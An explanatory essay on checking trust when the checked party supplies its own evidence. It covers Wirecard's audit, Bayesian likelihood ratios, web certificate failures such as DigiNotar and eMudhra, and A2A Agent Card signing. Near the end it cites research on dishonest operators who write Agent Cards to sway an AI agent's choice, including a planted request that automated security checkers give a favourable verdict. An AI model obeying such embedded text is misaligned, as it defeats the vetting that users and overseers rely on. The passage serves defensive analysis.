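# Verifying trust when the party being checked supplies the evidence

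## Why a check fails when the checked party says where to look

Verifying a claim means checking it against something other than the word of the person who made it. That gets difficult when the same person also supplies the evidence, as in telephone fraud. A caller says she works for your bank and that someone is emptying your account. When you hesitate, she gives you a number to ring for confirmation. The man who answers gives the bank's name and vouches for her. He could be her colleague or her accomplice, and the call would sound the same either way. The number on the back of your bank card would have been worth ringing, because the bank printed it there before she called.

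Companies and software often put people in this position. A developer may publish the results of safety tests it ran on its own AI model, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for someone) may supply a description of itself and a link for checking that description. A few terms make such cases easier to compare. The *verified party* is the company, person, model or agent whose trustworthiness is in question, here the caller. The *relying party* is whoever must decide whether to trust it, here you. A *verification pointer* is anything that directs the relying party to a place or method for checking a claim, such as a phone number, a link, a key's address, a named auditor or a chosen test. A *self-assertion* is a claim supported only by the word of the party making it. A *trust anchor* is something the relying party obtained independently of the verified party and accepts without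 further checking, like the number on the card. The fraud works because the caller gets you to use her pointer as if it were an anchor.

### What Wirecard's auditor accepted

Professionals can be misled in the same way. Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's DAX share index, reported large revenues from card payments that three partner firms in Dubai, the Philippines and Singapore supposedly processed for it. Little of that money reached Wirecard's own accounts. According to its books, most went into trust accounts in Asia, held by a trustee as security for the partners. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for close to a decade without finding big problems. Then, on 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that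 EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, about a quarter of the balance sheet. Four days later, the company's board conceded in *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the money probably did not exist.

The best public account of what had satisfied EY until then is Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), by accountants whom a German parliamentary committee appointed to examine EY's files. For the trust accounts in 2015 to 2017, they found the trust agreements and letters in which the trustee, a Singapore firm called Citadelle, confirmed the balances. The partners confirmed the balances too. The letters for 2015 and 2016 did not bear EY's address, and nothing in the files showed that the trustee had sent them directly to EY. The agreement the investigators cite as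 an example gave Wirecard no right to see bank statements. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned after press allegations, describes the same gap. For roughly €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts in 2016 to 2018, KPMG received the trustee's confirmations but no bank statements.

Critics have faulted EY for not requesting documents directly from OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the accounts. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, The Irish Times reported.

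One episode in the files closely resembles the bank call. PayEasy Solutions, the Philippine partner, accounted for about 13% of Wirecard's revenue in 2014, and in March 2015 EY's forensic staff tried to establish that it existed. Wirecard had given them an address in Makati, near Manila. A colleague went there, and the building's managers said that PayEasy had moved out but that they did not know when or where to. Its website did not load. The Philippine companies regulator still had the firm on its register but could not confirm that it was active. EY then seems to have raised its doubts with Wirecard's management, because on 13 March it received an explanation from PayEasy's financial controller, who wrote that the regulator's online records were out of date. She had e-mailed this to Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, who forwarded it to the finance chief, who forwarded it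 to the auditor, all within about half an hour. Rödl & Partner found no sign that anyone at EY checked the e-mail, and the memo on the exercise closed without objections. The investigators considered messages that reach an auditor through the client's board to be the client's internal evidence, regardless of the named sender.

In the same year's audit, EY wrote to a group of other customers who owed Wirecard €11.3 million and received outside confirmation for only 10% of that sum. For the rest, it accepted notes from Marsalek, a Wirecard executive, on whether the debts existed and could be collected.

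By the end of 2019 Citadelle had resigned and the money was supposedly in the Philippines under a new trustee. In March 2020 two banks apparently confirmed the balances in letters to EY. KPMG declined to judge the letters' reliability because they had not come to it directly from the neutral bank offices that handle such inquiries. In June EY went to the banks. According to BusinessWorld's *Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was 'spurious', BPI CEO says*, the chief executive of Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) told Reuters that the certificates were very clearly spurious and that EY had asked on 15 June whether they were real. The other bank, BDO Unibank (2020), told the Philippine stock exchange that Wirecard was not a client and that its officers' signatures on the document were forged.

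Staff at both banks appear to have helped. The Philippine News Agency reported in *BSP probes involvement of PH banks in alleged fraud* that BPI found a "very junior" assistant manager had signed its certificate, and that the central bank's governor, citing BDO, said a BDO marketing officer had fabricated the other. A certificate can therefore be false even when it comes from a real bank employee, which is why KPMG cared which office had answered.

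### The rule on confirmations

Auditing standards already have a rule against letting the checked party direct the check. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505, which covers confirmations from outside parties, requires the auditor to keep control of the request. Paragraph 7 of AUASB's *ASA 505 External Confirmations*, the Australian standard that conforms with ISA 505, lists what this involves: the auditor decides what to ask, chooses who should answer, makes sure the request is correctly addressed and the reply will come directly back, and sends the request. The guidance to the international standard adds that auditors should test some or all of the addresses first. If managers refuse to let a request go out, the auditor must ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid and reconsider the risk of fraud, according to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*.

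The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, is stricter about cash. Under its *AS 2310* (2023), auditors should either confirm cash held by third parties or check it directly in the records of a knowledgeable outside source. If a reply goes to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor should ask for it again, and treat the request as unanswered if nothing comes. In the Federal Register (2023), the regulator mentions enforcement cases against auditors other than Wirecard's for failing to follow the previous standard, including its requirement to keep control of confirmations.

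AS 2310 covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so it did not apply to EY's audits of Wirecard. Rödl & Partner judged EY by German professional standards, the only ones EY's audits referred to. Those standards let an auditor presume that documents are genuine unless something suggests otherwise. The investigators also worked only from the files and treated undocumented work as not done. The missing record of direct delivery is a serious gap, but it does not prove that the trustee's letters passed through Wirecard.

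Control of the request would not have been enough. The investigators found nothing unusual in how EY sent its requests to the three partners in 2015 to 2017 and received the replies, which reconciled with the books. But the settlement statements, screenshots, interviews and balance confirmations all rested mainly on what the partners said about themselves. Someone with the same name and identity number as a signatory of one of the trustee's letters was also company secretary at Senjo, the Singapore partner. Under AS 2310, the auditor should weigh what is known about a respondent's motives and objectivity. That is the right instruction, but the auditor has to learn about those motives from someone. The investigators suggested writing directly to the merchants whose payments the partners were supposed to be processing.

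### Where the questions stop

Each of these answers raises another question. The trustee's letter supports the balance, but we then need a reason to trust the trustee. This is the *regress of trust*, in which each piece of evidence needs further evidence before anyone can trust it. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of around the second century AD, recorded arguments, traditionally credited to Agrippa, that any chain of reasons must go on for ever, circle back to something it was meant to support, or stop at something unproved.

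Wirecard's paperwork is circular, since PayEasy's own e-mail was evidence that PayEasy existed. The paperwork also stops at the trustees without showing that they were reliable. KPMG asked for any assessment of the first trustee's reliability and received none. It also received none for the second trustee, whom Wirecard had reportedly appointed on the first one's recommendation.

A source's own reports can't establish that it is reliable, though philosophers took some effort to say precisely why. In "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000), Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She combines that belief with the reading to conclude that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks harmless, but she would have reached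 the same conclusion with a gauge stuck at "full". Stewart Cohen argued in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) that the same problem affects any theory that lets us learn from a source before knowing that it is reliable. Thomas Reid made the everyday version of this point in 1785, when he wrote that if a man's honesty is in doubt, it is ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him.

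The usual reply is that we have to start somewhere. James Van Cleve, for one, has argued that if we may not rely on eyesight or memory until we have proved them reliable, we end up knowing nothing, because any proof would use eyesight or memory. This seems right about eyesight, but it is much less reassuring to someone judging a company, because a company, unlike one's senses taken as a whole, can be checked from outside.

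A trust anchor, such as the phone number on a bank card, is also a stopping point, and a sceptic can fairly object that it is unproved because a thief might have printed the card. For most practical purposes, it is more useful to ask who chose the stopping point. The caller chose the number she read out but had no say in the one on the card.

Evidence from the party being checked can still count against it. The summary accounts that the Dubai partner sent EY for 2016 stated a gross margin of $106 million, but the partner's own figures gave $205 million. An auditor who caught the discrepancy would have had good reason to doubt the accounts. Consistent accounts would have shown little, because a competent bookkeeper can make false figures add up.

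### How much a passed test is worth

Probability theory puts a size on the difference between good and bad evidence. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how trustworthy the checked party seemed before the evidence, and the posterior odds how trustworthy it should seem afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the checked party is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the party is not. Suppose the relying party starts from even odds and a trustworthy party always passes the check.

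| Evidence | Chance that an untrustworthy party produces it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of trustworthiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that any liar would also make | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| A pass on one test, which the party did not choose | 5% | 20 | about 95% |
| A pass on the best of ten such tests, which the party picked | about 40% | about 2.5 | about 71% |

The first row is the bank caller. Her accomplice will confirm her story whether she is honest or not, so the ratio is 1 and the confirmation shouldn't change your estimate of her honesty. In the last row, an untrustworthy party fails any one test 95% of the time. If the tests are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that it has at least one pass to show. With fifty tests to choose from, that chance rises to about 92%, and the evidence is nearly worthless.

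This is dangerous because the relying party may see the same evidence, one passed test, in both the second and third rows. Someone who does not know about the other nine tests will believe 95% when the correct figure is 71%. The remedy is to choose the test in advance or insist on seeing every result. Ten passes out of ten would be overwhelming evidence if the tests were independent, but in practice they seldom are.

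A party's chance of being trustworthy after a pass also depends on its chance before the test. If a party seems only 10% likely to be trustworthy, a pass on the single test raises that to about 69%, while a pass on the best of ten raises it to only about 22%.

A self-assertion can also be stronger evidence than the first row shows if liars risk punishment. If the threat of prosecution stops half of all liars from making a claim, the claim has a ratio of 2 and raises a 50% probability to about 67%. This is one reason to want signed statements backed by legal penalties, though the penalties for false accounts did not stop Wirecard from reporting cash that did not exist. A confession is stronger still, because hardly any company hiding a €1.9 billion shortfall would announce that the money probably did not exist. When Wirecard's board did so, its word alone was strong evidence.

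### Carrying evidence and controlling it

Evidence can still be trustworthy when the party being checked supplies it. A traveller carries her own passport to the border, but the officer has good reason to believe it. A state issued it and made it hard to alter, and the officer learned what a genuine one looks like from the state, not from her. She doesn't control what the passport says, though she can choose whether to present it and, if she has two, which one.

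Auditors insist on direct replies because anyone who forwards a scanned letter can change it on the way. If any change to the letter would be detected, how it reached the auditor would matter much less.

Computers can supply that protection. A *hash* is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a text of any length. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code, and with a good procedure nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. A *digital signature* combines a hash with a pair of linked keys. The signer generates both keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. She uses the secret key and the hash of a text to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. A valid signature establishes that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that text, but not who the holder is or whether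 the text is true.

Both limits would have mattered in Manila. A forger can quickly generate a pair of keys, sign a bank certificate and attach the public key, and the signature will check out. An auditor who used that key would be making the same mistake as someone who verifies a caller by phoning the caller's accomplice. The auditor has to get the key from the bank separately, or with a certificate from a third party that identifies the key's owner, and then somebody must vouch for the third party. A signature also would not have helped against a trustee willing to sign for money it did not hold.

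### Points of control

The passport example suggests asking, for any check, at which stages the party being checked could have influenced it. There are five *points of control*: framing the claim, producing the evidence, choosing the checker, paying the checker and publishing the result. A party can have no control at one point and dominant control at the next, and Wirecard's collapse offers an example of each.

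Wirecard presented the trust money as cash, which made its balance sheet look much stronger. EY's staff at first classed the money as another kind of financial asset. They changed their minds because of the argument that Wirecard could replace the deposits with a bank guarantee within three months. Rödl & Partner found nothing in the files to show that Wirecard could have obtained one.

KPMG set the scope and methods of its Wirecard investigation itself, but still depended on Wirecard and its partners for documents. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging papers that KPMG had asked to see, while denying any part in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

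Choosing the checker includes choosing who will answer the checker's questions. EY's questions about the trust money went to a trustee that Wirecard companies had hired. Wirecard also paid EY, as audited companies generally pay their auditors.

On 28 April 2020, hours after receiving KPMG's report and before releasing it, Wirecard announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that the investigation had identified no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. But KPMG had written that the evidence it received for the partner revenues was not sufficient for a forensic investigation.

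## Web certificates: sites that present their own proof of identity

When you open a secure website, it supplies both a claim about its identity and the evidence for that claim, as the caller from the bank did. Impostors still seldom intercept the card numbers people type into such sites every day, because the browser compares the evidence with something it already had before it contacted the site.

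The site's evidence is a *certificate*, a small signed file that links a domain name, such as your bank's, to a public key. Organisations called *certificate authorities* issue these files, and their main job is to check that the applicant controls the domain. Typically the authority gives the applicant a random value to put on the site or in the domain's records, then looks for it there. An attacker who could divert the authority's internet traffic might pass this check for someone else's domain, so since 2025 the industry's rules have required authorities to repeat the check from several places on the internet.

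### Where the browser stops asking

Your bank's server usually sends a chain of two certificates. The first contains the bank's domain name and public key, and is signed with the key of the second, called an *intermediate* certificate. The intermediate is signed with the key of the authority's *root* certificate. Sophos (2020) gives two reasons for using intermediates: an authority can let its offices and partners sign certificates without sharing its master key, and browsers have fewer roots to keep track of. Firefox's list held 138 roots in July 2020.

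The browser then makes four checks:

1. It compares the domain name in the bank's certificate with the one you asked for, and looks at the expiry date.
2. It checks the signature on the bank's certificate, using the intermediate's public key.
3. It checks the signature on the intermediate, using the root's public key. It takes this key from a list on your own device, the *root store*.
4. It makes the server prove that it holds the secret key belonging to the bank's certificate. Certificates are public and anyone can send a copy, so the server has to sign a record of the conversation so far, which includes a fresh random number from the browser.

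The regress stops when the browser takes the root's key from its own list. Everything else in the chain came from the site.

A root certificate is signed only with its own key, so its signature is no evidence that it can be trusted. The same is true of any *self-signed* certificate, which anyone can make in a few seconds and a criminal can make in your bank's name. The root and the criminal's certificate have the same form and differ only in how they reached your device. If your employer's IT department installs its own self-signed root on your laptop, that root becomes a trust anchor too. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Chrome may show a warning or an error page when a certificate comes from an authority that neither Chrome nor the user's settings recognise.

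The list comes with the browser or operating system, so you rely on Google, Apple, Mozilla or Microsoft to have chosen well. Somebody still has to check their choices, but at least neither the bank nor the criminal decided which company would make them.

The weak point is the number of organisations that browsers trust to issue certificates. Every major browser accepts roughly a hundred, according to MK in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any domain, so a forger needs to compromise only the weakest. Suppose each authority had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of a hundred would be compromised that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same arithmetic helps a party that can run ten tests and present only the best result.

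### Asking whether a certificate is still good

A certificate can become unsafe to trust before it expires, for example if someone steals the site's secret key. The issuer should then *revoke* it. Certificates often contain a verification pointer, an address where the browser can download the issuer's list of revoked certificates or check a single one. *Technical Information about Root Certificates*, which the Indian certificate authority eMudhra submitted when it applied to join Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, gives an address of each kind, both on eMudhra's own domain.

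The site gives the browser the address for checking whether its certificate has been revoked, but the site cannot change that address because it is part of the text the issuer signed. However, the check reveals to the issuer which sites you visit, and an attacker who controls your connection can block it. Browsers have generally loaded the site anyway when no answer came, because otherwise a fault at one issuer could make thousands of sites unreachable.

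*Stapling* lets a site tell visitors whether its own certificate has been revoked. The site regularly asks the issuer for the certificate's status and sends the reply to each visitor along with the certificate chain. This is safe because the reply carries the issuer's signature, the certificate's serial number and an expiry time. Without the issuer's key, the site cannot change "revoked" to "good". It can only withhold the reply, or keep sending an old favourable one until that expires, usually within days. An issuer can add a flag to the certificate that makes a stapled reply compulsory, but not every browser enforces it.

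However the answer arrives, it can be no more reliable than the issuer's knowledge of which certificates it has issued and the issuer's control of its own keys.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that browsers trusted worldwide, lost control of its certificate servers in 2011. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the security company Fox-IT. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and did not consider the list complete. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, which generally also stored the logs. Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so a log with no suspicious entries could not rule out further false certificates.

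DigiNotar discovered some of the certificates on 19 July, after a routine test that had stopped working was repaired. It revoked them, brought in an outside security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate covering the sites under Google's main domain. In August somebody used that certificate to pose as Google to people in Iran, most likely by corrupting the servers that translate domain names into network addresses.

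The revocation pointer was useless against this because browsers that followed it queried DigiNotar about a certificate the company did not know existed. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar finally changed its service on 1 September to approve only the certificates it recognised.

Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had sent queries about the false Google certificate, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number of people affected, because many users can share an address, one user can have several, and some old browsers never sent queries.

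The attack came to light because Chrome checked more than the certificate chain. Google had built extra checks on its own sites' certificates into the browser, a practice known as *pinning*. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome was blocking the site. A browser that checked only the chain would have accepted the certificate. Google could add the extra checks because it made both the browser and the website.

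Nobody could identify every certificate the intruder had signed, so no revocation list could be complete. Browser makers instead removed DigiNotar's roots, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### Making authorities publish what they issue

Google could protect its own domains from DigiNotar, but most site owners had no way to learn that a stranger held a certificate in their name. *Certificate Transparency* gives them one. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but anyone who wants browsers to accept it must publish it first.

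Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends the certificate's contents to several public logs. Each log's operator returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time, traditionally a day. The authority puts these timestamps into the finished certificate. When you open the site, your browser checks the operators' signatures against a list of log keys from the browser maker. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains.

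Outsiders also need a way to catch an operator who breaks the promise or later deletes an entry. So the operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. The operator then signs and publishes this top hash, which depends on every entry in the log.

The log's operator can prove that a certificate is in the log without handing over the other entries. In a log with eight entries, the checker hashes the certificate, combines the result with the hash of the neighbouring entry, combines that with the hash of the neighbouring pair, and then with the hash of the other four. If the final result equals the published top hash, the certificate is in the log. This *inclusion proof* requires three hashes from the operator, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a billion entries (about 2³⁰) therefore needs about 30 hashes, which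 at the usual 32 bytes each total less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that a newer top hash covers everything the older one did, in the same order, which makes the log *append-only*.

This mathematics does not prevent an operator from keeping two versions of a log, showing one to the victim and the other to everyone else. People have to compare top hashes to detect that. While opening a page, browsers generally check only the signed promises and leave the proofs to others. They are trusting the log operators at that moment, which is a good reason to require more than one log.

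Logging still severely constrains forgers. Browsers that require timestamps from the logs reject a forged certificate that was never logged, and logging it creates public evidence of the forgery that names the issuing authority.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Evidence in a public log is useful only if somebody reads it. Cloudflare runs a free directory service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that turns domain names into network addresses. Someone impersonating the service could see which sites people were looking up and send them to the wrong ones. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

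Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days.

All twelve certificates were in public logs, yet about eighteen months passed after the first was issued before someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported it through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare reacted on 3 September, after Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public Mozilla mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

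Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it operates logs itself and runs a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates for their domains. It admits to three failures. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filtering was too weak for the number of certificates it handles, so staff could not keep up with manual review. And it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. Cloudflare has since stopped e-mailing customers about certificates it issued for them itself, so the alerts they still receive are more likely to matter.

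Even this late discovery depended on luck, because Fina published the certificates when it could have left them unlogged. Most software that looks up domain names does not require signed timestamps, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well against it.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a matching secret key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and control of the victim's traffic. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Fina told Cloudflare that the secret keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare said it had no way to verify this, and it kept looking for signs of misuse.

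### Audits that the authorities buy

Browser makers require authorities to undergo regular audits under a standard such as WebTrust or a European equivalent, and do not usually inspect the authorities in person. The authority chooses and pays the auditor, which gives it control over two of the five points. Often it frames the claim as well. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited DigiNotar before the break-in. Under the WebTrust standard, the auditor's task was to give an opinion on management's own assertion that it had effective controls and protected its keys throughout their lives.

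Fox-IT then found guessable passwords, unpatched software and no antivirus protection, according to SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*. An audit does not cover what happens after it ends, but weaknesses like these rarely develop suddenly.

A more recent and simpler failure occurred in April 2025, when eMudhra held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which an authority generates its keys. eMudhra said its staff used weak keys by mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026). The error affected eight intermediate certificates. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reported that one secret key was the number four when it should have been a random 384-bit number. Researchers could guess the keys in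 under a second, according to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. Anyone who guessed them could sign a certificate for any website.

The flaw could be detected from public information because a public key is calculated from its secret key in a fixed way. Someone who calculates the public keys for the secret keys one, two, three and four finds a match on the fourth try. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that the certificates had been public for about eighteen months before a researcher noticed. Browser makers expect audit reports every year, so one covering April 2025 should have been finished well before the discovery in October 2026. If an auditor reviewed the ceremony, the review did not keep the keys out of use. The test that exposed them required neither access to eMudhra nor its permission.

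Forged certificates would still have needed timestamps to work in the major browsers. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of misuse so far and that a safeguard in those browsers would have exposed any attempt. Other software had less protection. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) reported that, as of 30 October, the company was still tracking how much of the internet remained exposed.

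eMudhra's answer to the loss of confidence was another review. It appointed KPMG as an "independent external reviewer", according to Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). KPMG showed at Wirecard that a reviewer whom the company appoints can still deliver unwelcome findings. But the company again chose the checker, and browser makers did not wait for the result.

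### How browser makers remove an authority

Google requires each authority on Chrome's list to offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) applied this rule in announcing the removal of Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. As Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* recounts, Google cited a pattern of worrying behaviour over the past year rather than one disastrous breach. Google also said that it expects authorities to show real improvement after an incident. Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from the affected roots after 31 July 2025.

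The eMudhra case moved faster. A researcher reported the weak keys to Google on the evening of Saturday 17 October 2026. By the following Tuesday, when Google published *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), it had sent Chrome a list of the eight keys to block. Users did not have to update or restart the browser. Chrome also did not have to follow the revocation pointers in the certificates, which was fortunate because someone who knows an intermediate's secret key may also be able to sign false revocation answers for the certificates issued under it.

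Google also removed one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome's list and began asking how the company handled its other keys. According to The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026), eMudhra maintained that it had acted diligently, but Chrome's team said the scrutiny eMudhra faced did not excuse late answers, and Mozilla shared the concern. eMudhra later apologised for the flaw, and on 22 October it said it would leave the global web certificate business.

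Google's Chrome Root Program wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra's answers did not convincingly show that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would therefore reject new certificates from the remaining root after 16 November. Unlike Wirecard's auditor, which let a forwarded e-mail settle its doubts, Chrome counted an unconvincing answer against the company that gave it.

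Chrome decides whether a certificate is "new" by its earliest signed timestamp rather than the date written in it. The issuing authority writes that date and can falsify it. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an old hash function. An authority would need a log operator's help to backdate a signed timestamp.

Removal in stages spares sites that did nothing wrong, since certificates issued before the deadline keep working. An emergency block makes no exception for those certificates. In Mozilla's *eMudhra* case file, staff linked to complaints that two Indian government sites, including the one where small businesses register, would no longer load in Firefox.

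### The power of the list's owners

The regress therefore ends with a few unelected companies, most of them American. If Chrome rejects an authority, that authority can hardly sell web certificates, because no site wants to turn away Chrome's users. eMudhra was one of the few Indian authorities on the major lists. Google also runs its own authority, transparency logs and some of the world's busiest websites, so it writes rules for its competitors.

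Those rules cover much more than misconduct. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* describes a 2025 policy under which a root on Chrome's list may be used only to identify websites, even outside Chrome, so it cannot also be used to sign e-mail or software. From September 2027 Google will allow each authority only two active roots for websites, so DigiCert, a large American authority, is moving its customers to new ones. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google gave sites just over three months to replace any certificate that depends on an authority's key of one common type, as part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that have not replaced those certificates.

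The European Union has tried to limit this power with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise a class of certificates from authorities that member states supervise. During drafting, browser makers and hundreds of researchers objected that the law would keep browsers from dropping a bad authority quickly. The final text lets browsers take precautionary measures when there are substantiated concerns about a security breach.

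Google's defence is its rule that an authority has no right to a place on the list and keeps one only while it does Chrome's users more good than harm. Its team explains removals on public mailing lists, and Mozilla discusses cases in public files. Chrome Root Program also notes that a user or an organisation can choose to keep trusting a root that Chrome has dropped.

The power is optional in principle, but that last option mostly helps organisations that manage their own computers, because a shop cannot ask every customer to change a browser setting. Google also judges whether it has applied its own test fairly.

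Still, someone has to choose the trust anchors, and browser makers have a better claim to do so than the authorities or the sites. They lose users if an attacker reads people's e-mail through their product, whereas an authority earns money from each customer it approves. Keeping separate lists also limits the harm from a bad choice. Mozilla, Apple and Google had not included Fina, so its twelve certificates posed no danger to most of their users. If every browser relied on a single list, whether Google's or a government's, no other list would limit the harm from a mistake in it.

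### What a valid certificate leaves open

If the certificate authority did its job, a valid certificate shows that your connection leads to someone who controls the domain name in the address bar, but not that this person is honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of your bank's name controls that domain and can obtain a genuine certificate for it, often free and within minutes. The encryption then stops others from reading your password, but the fraudster still receives it. A valid certificate is therefore very weak evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

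Authorities sold a partial remedy, the *extended validation* certificate, for which they also checked that a legally registered company ran the site. Browsers displayed the company's name beside the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payments firm, and obtained an extended validation certificate for it in which every statement was true. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar.

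## Agent Cards: AI agents that describe and sign for themselves

A web certificate identifies whoever controls a domain. Someone choosing an AI agent for a job also needs to know what the agent can do, who runs it and whether it works properly. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the agent's own operator supplies the first answers to these questions.

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find each other and pass on tasks. The Linux Foundation now governs the protocol, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Each agent has an *Agent Card*, a file that lists its name, its skills, the addresses for sending it tasks and the ways to log in. The card may also name the company behind the agent. Operators normally publish it at a fixed path on the agent's own domain, so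 anyone who knows the domain can find it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets clients find cards in catalogues or use preconfigured addresses.

The client reading the card is usually software too. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an agent with work to delegate loads the card's text into its language model and decides, without human review, whether to use the other agent. A dishonest operator can therefore write the card to sway that decision. The paper lists ten ways to do this, including adding impressive but unsupported accuracy figures and inserting a request that any automated security checker give a favourable verdict.

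### How version 1.0 signs a card

Signing is optional. An operator who wants to sign a card follows four steps:

1. Remove any fields left at their default values, and the field that will hold the signature, since a signature cannot cover itself.
2. Put the remaining text into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. Two programs may lay out the same card differently, and without a standard form one extra space would change the hash and make the signature fail.
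3. Write a short header that gives the signing method and an identifier for the key, called `kid`. The header may also give a web address for downloading the public key, called `jku`.
4. Sign the header and the card together.

The client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature against the public key. Under the specification, the client can get that key either by following the identifier and address in the header or from a store of keys it already trusts. These options provide very different levels of assurance. The address in the header is a verification pointer supplied by the party being checked, whereas a key that the client obtained separately can be a trust anchor.

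### A payments agent with a valid signature

Suppose your company's purchasing agent needs another agent to pay foreign suppliers and finds an unfamiliar one called Harbour Payments. According to its card, Harbour holds ISO 27001 certification, which outside auditors grant to organisations that manage information security to a recognised standard. The card is signed, and the signature's header points to a key on Harbour's own website. Your agent downloads the key and confirms that the signature is valid.

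Your agent has now confirmed that the card is exactly what the key's holder signed. Without that protection, anyone who could alter the card on the way could redirect your payments. Here, the web certificate for Harbour's site already protected the card and the key, because your agent fetched both over an encrypted connection to the site. The signature adds more when the card arrives by another route. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, notes that the signature still protects a card that has been through a registry or stored in a cache. Your agent can also keep the key and use it to check whether next month's card has the same signer.

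The card's signature is not evidence that the operator holds the certification the card claims. Within an hour, a fraudster could register a domain, generate keys, write the same claim and sign it, and your agent's check would succeed. Honest and dishonest operators can pass the check equally easily, so the likelihood ratio is 1. To verify the claim, your agent would have to ask the body that supposedly issued the certificate, and find that body without using a link from the card.

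A signature alone does not prove that the company named on a card provided it. According to the specification, a signature lets clients verify that a card comes from "the claimed provider", but this works only if the client already knows which key belongs to that provider. In the specification's sample card, which uses placeholder names, the company's website is on one domain while the agent and its signing key are on another. A client that took the key from the address in the signature's header would have no evidence connecting the key to the company.

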